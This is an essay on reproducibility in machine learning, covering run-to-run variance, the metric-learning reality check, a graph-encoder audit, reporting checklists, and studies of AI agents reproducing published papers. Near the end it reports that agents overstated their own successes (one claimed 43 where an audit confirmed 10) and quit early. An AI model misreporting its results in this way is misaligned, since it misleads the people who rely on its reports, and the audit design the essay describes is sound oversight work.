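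This agrees with Bouthillier and colleagues' finding that the test set often limits precision, and it suggests that a larger test set can be as useful as more seeds. For two-class tasks, Jordan derives that the variance between runs is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. With a 5% error rate, the standard deviation is 0.5 points for 1,000 examples and 0.16 for 10,000. One run per method may be too few even so, because the published score includes this noise. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.15 takes about 36 runs per method.

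Jordan's conclusion applies to networks that have trained long enough and are tested on data like their training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy between runs, given unlimited test data, was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on drawings. The conclusion is also only about accuracy, and two equally accurate networks can have different representations. In the disentanglement study by Locatello and colleagues, sampling noise in the scores was only a minor problem, so the different random seeds had produced codes that really differed.

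### Metric learning under equal conditions

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, identified other reasons for the gains that metric-learning papers had credited to new training objectives, or losses:

- A widely cited paper from 2017 used ResNet50 and compared its results with methods that used GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, the nearest neighbour of a bird photograph showed the same species 48.7% of the time with ResNet50 and 41.1% with GoogLeNet.
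- Most papers described a simple random crop, but the published code of some recent ones also varied the size and shape of the crop.
- The code for a 2019 paper froze the encoder's normalisation layers. A comment in the code put the benefit at two points on the bird dataset, but the paper did not mention it.
- Most papers had no validation set. Their authors checked the test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value.

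The older methods also had unrealistically low scores. Many papers copied results for the contrastive and triplet losses, both from 2006, and these results seem to come from a 2016 paper. That paper's implementation used only a small fraction of the pairs and triplets available in each batch, and set the triplet loss's main hyperparameter to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Many papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss when comparing against such low scores.

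Musgrave and colleagues then tested 14 methods with the same encoder, output length, crops and batch size. They tuned each method automatically for 50 rounds on validation data and then did ten final runs of each. The table shows the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| Loss (year) | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ImageNet weights only | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
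| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA (2017) | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| SoftTriple (2019) | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
| FastAP (2019) | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

The contrastive loss had the highest score of all 14 methods on birds. Musgrave and colleagues conclude that newer methods are marginally better at most, which is slightly too harsh. CosFace beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points on cars, and the 95% intervals of ±0.2 and ±0.4 are far too narrow for chance to explain the gap. But this is a relative improvement of about 5% over the contrastive loss's 81.8, a small fraction of what the papers had reported. The shared batch size of 32 also put at least one method at a disadvantage, since FastAP caught up with the others on birds when the batch size rose to 256.

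### A similar audit of graph encoders

Copetti and colleagues found that simple averages of neighbouring nodes' features beat the typical pretrained encoder on their six main graphs. They then looked for conditions that would reverse this result. They had written down beforehand that, to count as a reversal, pretraining had to lead by at least one point, with a 95% interval above zero, on a specified number of graphs.

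Tuning each objective separately narrowed the gap on Cora and Coauthor CS to 0.01 points and put pretraining 1.35 points ahead on PubMed, but pretraining still trailed by 2.4 points on CiteSeer. With only one labelled example per class, pretraining led by 8.7 points on Cora and 2.0 on Coauthor CS. However, its lead was not large enough on the required four of seven graphs at any number of labels. On a new graph of Wikipedia articles, pretraining trailed by 0.8 points.

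The last check used three graphs on which neighbours often belong to different classes, so averaging features over neighbours can destroy information. On Roman-empire, the averaged features scored 44.8% and the raw features 64.5%. Comparing pretraining with the averaged features alone would have overstated its benefit. The researchers therefore added a third simple option, which places the raw, once-averaged and twice-averaged features side by side, and it scored 76.0%. The average pretrained encoder did not beat the best simple option by the required percentage point on any of the three graphs.

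These results describe the average objective, but practitioners can choose a specific one. When the researchers picked one tuned objective per graph by its validation score, it beat the averaged features on three of the six main graphs, by 1.7, 1.7 and 0.5 points. They made this selection after seeing the other results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the tests with rules fixed in advance.

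### What can each remedy catch?

Musgrave and colleagues could find the frozen layers and the different crops only because the papers they examined had released code. Releasing the preprocessed data and the exact split would also show what data the encoder received. But code normally contains only the final configuration, not the ones the group tried and abandoned, so it can't show that one method was tuned over 200 configurations and another over 3.

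Conference checklists ask for that kind of information, which papers often leave out. In 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% gave the best settings, 10% the number of configurations tried and 8% the ranges searched. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, made a checklist compulsory in 2019, but its papers still omit details. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked 100 papers from the 2025 conference for the amount of computing needed to produce one central result, and only 20 stated it directly. A checklist also can't make a comparison fair, because authors can truthfully declare that they reported their tuning budget even if the rival method had a much smaller one.

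Reporting several seeds guards against a lucky run, but not against an error that every run shares. If the 2017 metric-learning paper had included ten runs with ResNet50 and ten with GoogLeNet, its confidence intervals would have been narrow, but the difference would still have come largely from the encoder.

Simple baselines can show when a score is achievable without learning. Musgrave and colleagues computed normalised mutual information, a standard metric in the field, for networks with random weights. On the product dataset, which has roughly 20,000 classes, these networks scored between 73 and 81 out of 100. But a baseline is only useful if someone has tried to make it work. The copied contrastive scores made new methods look better than they would have looked with no baseline.

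Running all defensible configurations shows whether a conclusion depends on one arbitrary choice. Two ways of scaling the data, three encoders and two recipes make 12 combinations, or 480 training runs for eight methods with five seeds each. Adding a second probe doubles the number of scores without requiring new encoders. A group without enough compute could draw combinations at random and use each one for every method. The result still depends on which configurations are judged defensible, just as the 37% share of variance due to the objective in the disentanglement study depended on the range of settings. An average over all configurations also doesn't measure how well each method performs after tuning.

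Benchmarks built by other people remove the temptation to choose data that suit one's own method, as the light tunnel did for causal methods. But the builders' choices can also affect the results, as FastAP's batch size shows. According to Dodge and colleagues, public leaderboards also don't show how much tuning each entry received. The winner among many entries, like the best of many runs, also benefits from chance. If 100 equally good methods each submit one run, the winner will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Bouthillier and colleagues accept that the choice of winner is partly arbitrary in competitions with hundreds of entries.

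These remedies have little effect unless someone does the checking, and that work has traditionally earned little credit. NeurIPS now invites papers that replicate published claims, including confirmations of earlier results, and papers on AI tools for replication.

### How reliably can AI agents reproduce published results?

Salunkhe and colleagues gave four AI agents the same 100 NeurIPS papers. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance one central result and a tolerance around it. The result usually came from the experiment that supported the main claim with the least computation. The agents received the paper, any materials its authors had released, and enough GPU time. A separate language model then checked the logs and outputs rather than relying on the agents' reports.

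| What the authors released | Share of papers at the conference | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

The remaining papers had no experiments or depended on material the researchers could not access. The agents' most common mistake was to write the method themselves without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. They also gave up early. On average, failed attempts used only 29% of the available computing time.

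These rates probably understate what agents can do now. To save money, the study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini, the families that include the strongest current models. Recent models have also nearly solved CORE-Bench, an earlier test in which agents only have to rerun code already known to work. However, some of the released code may have been in the agents' training data, which would inflate the first two rates.

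A failed attempt to reproduce a result is weak evidence against the paper. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand, so the researchers can't tell whether the agent made a subtle mistake, the seed was unlucky or the published number was wrong. The agents' own verdicts were also unreliable. One reported 43 successes when the audit confirmed 10, and another reported 19 when the audit confirmed 27.

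In a much larger but less controlled effort in summer 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents over 19 days to check 2,226 papers from ICML, another leading AI conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every examined claim in 12% (266 papers). At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single agent's report should not be treated as conclusive.

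Many of these tests were small. The organisers offered the first 750 applicants $20 each in computing credit, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. At the price Salunkhe and colleagues assume, $20 pays for ten hours on one high-end processor, but they allowed an average of about 26 hours per attempt. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the participant JIghomena tested a paper on processing long texts by giving a different model ten mathematics problems, and correctly labelled the result toy-scale.

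Agents also find some errors more easily than others. According to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), automated checkers detected nearly all deliberately inserted execution failures when they had the logs, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Undisclosed crops and frozen layers are examples of such mismatches.

In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, an attempt cost $12.21 on average, and a confirmed reproduction cost $66. Computing time made up 78% of the total, so the agent's own work cost less than $3 per attempt. Agents therefore make the labour of checking cheap, but a comparison with 63 runs per method still requires computing time for every run. Someone also has to ask for the right experiment. An agent that reran the 2017 metric-learning paper with its original ResNet50 might well have confirmed the published score. Testing whether the new loss caused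 the improvement would have required training the older losses on the same encoder, with the same amount of tuning.
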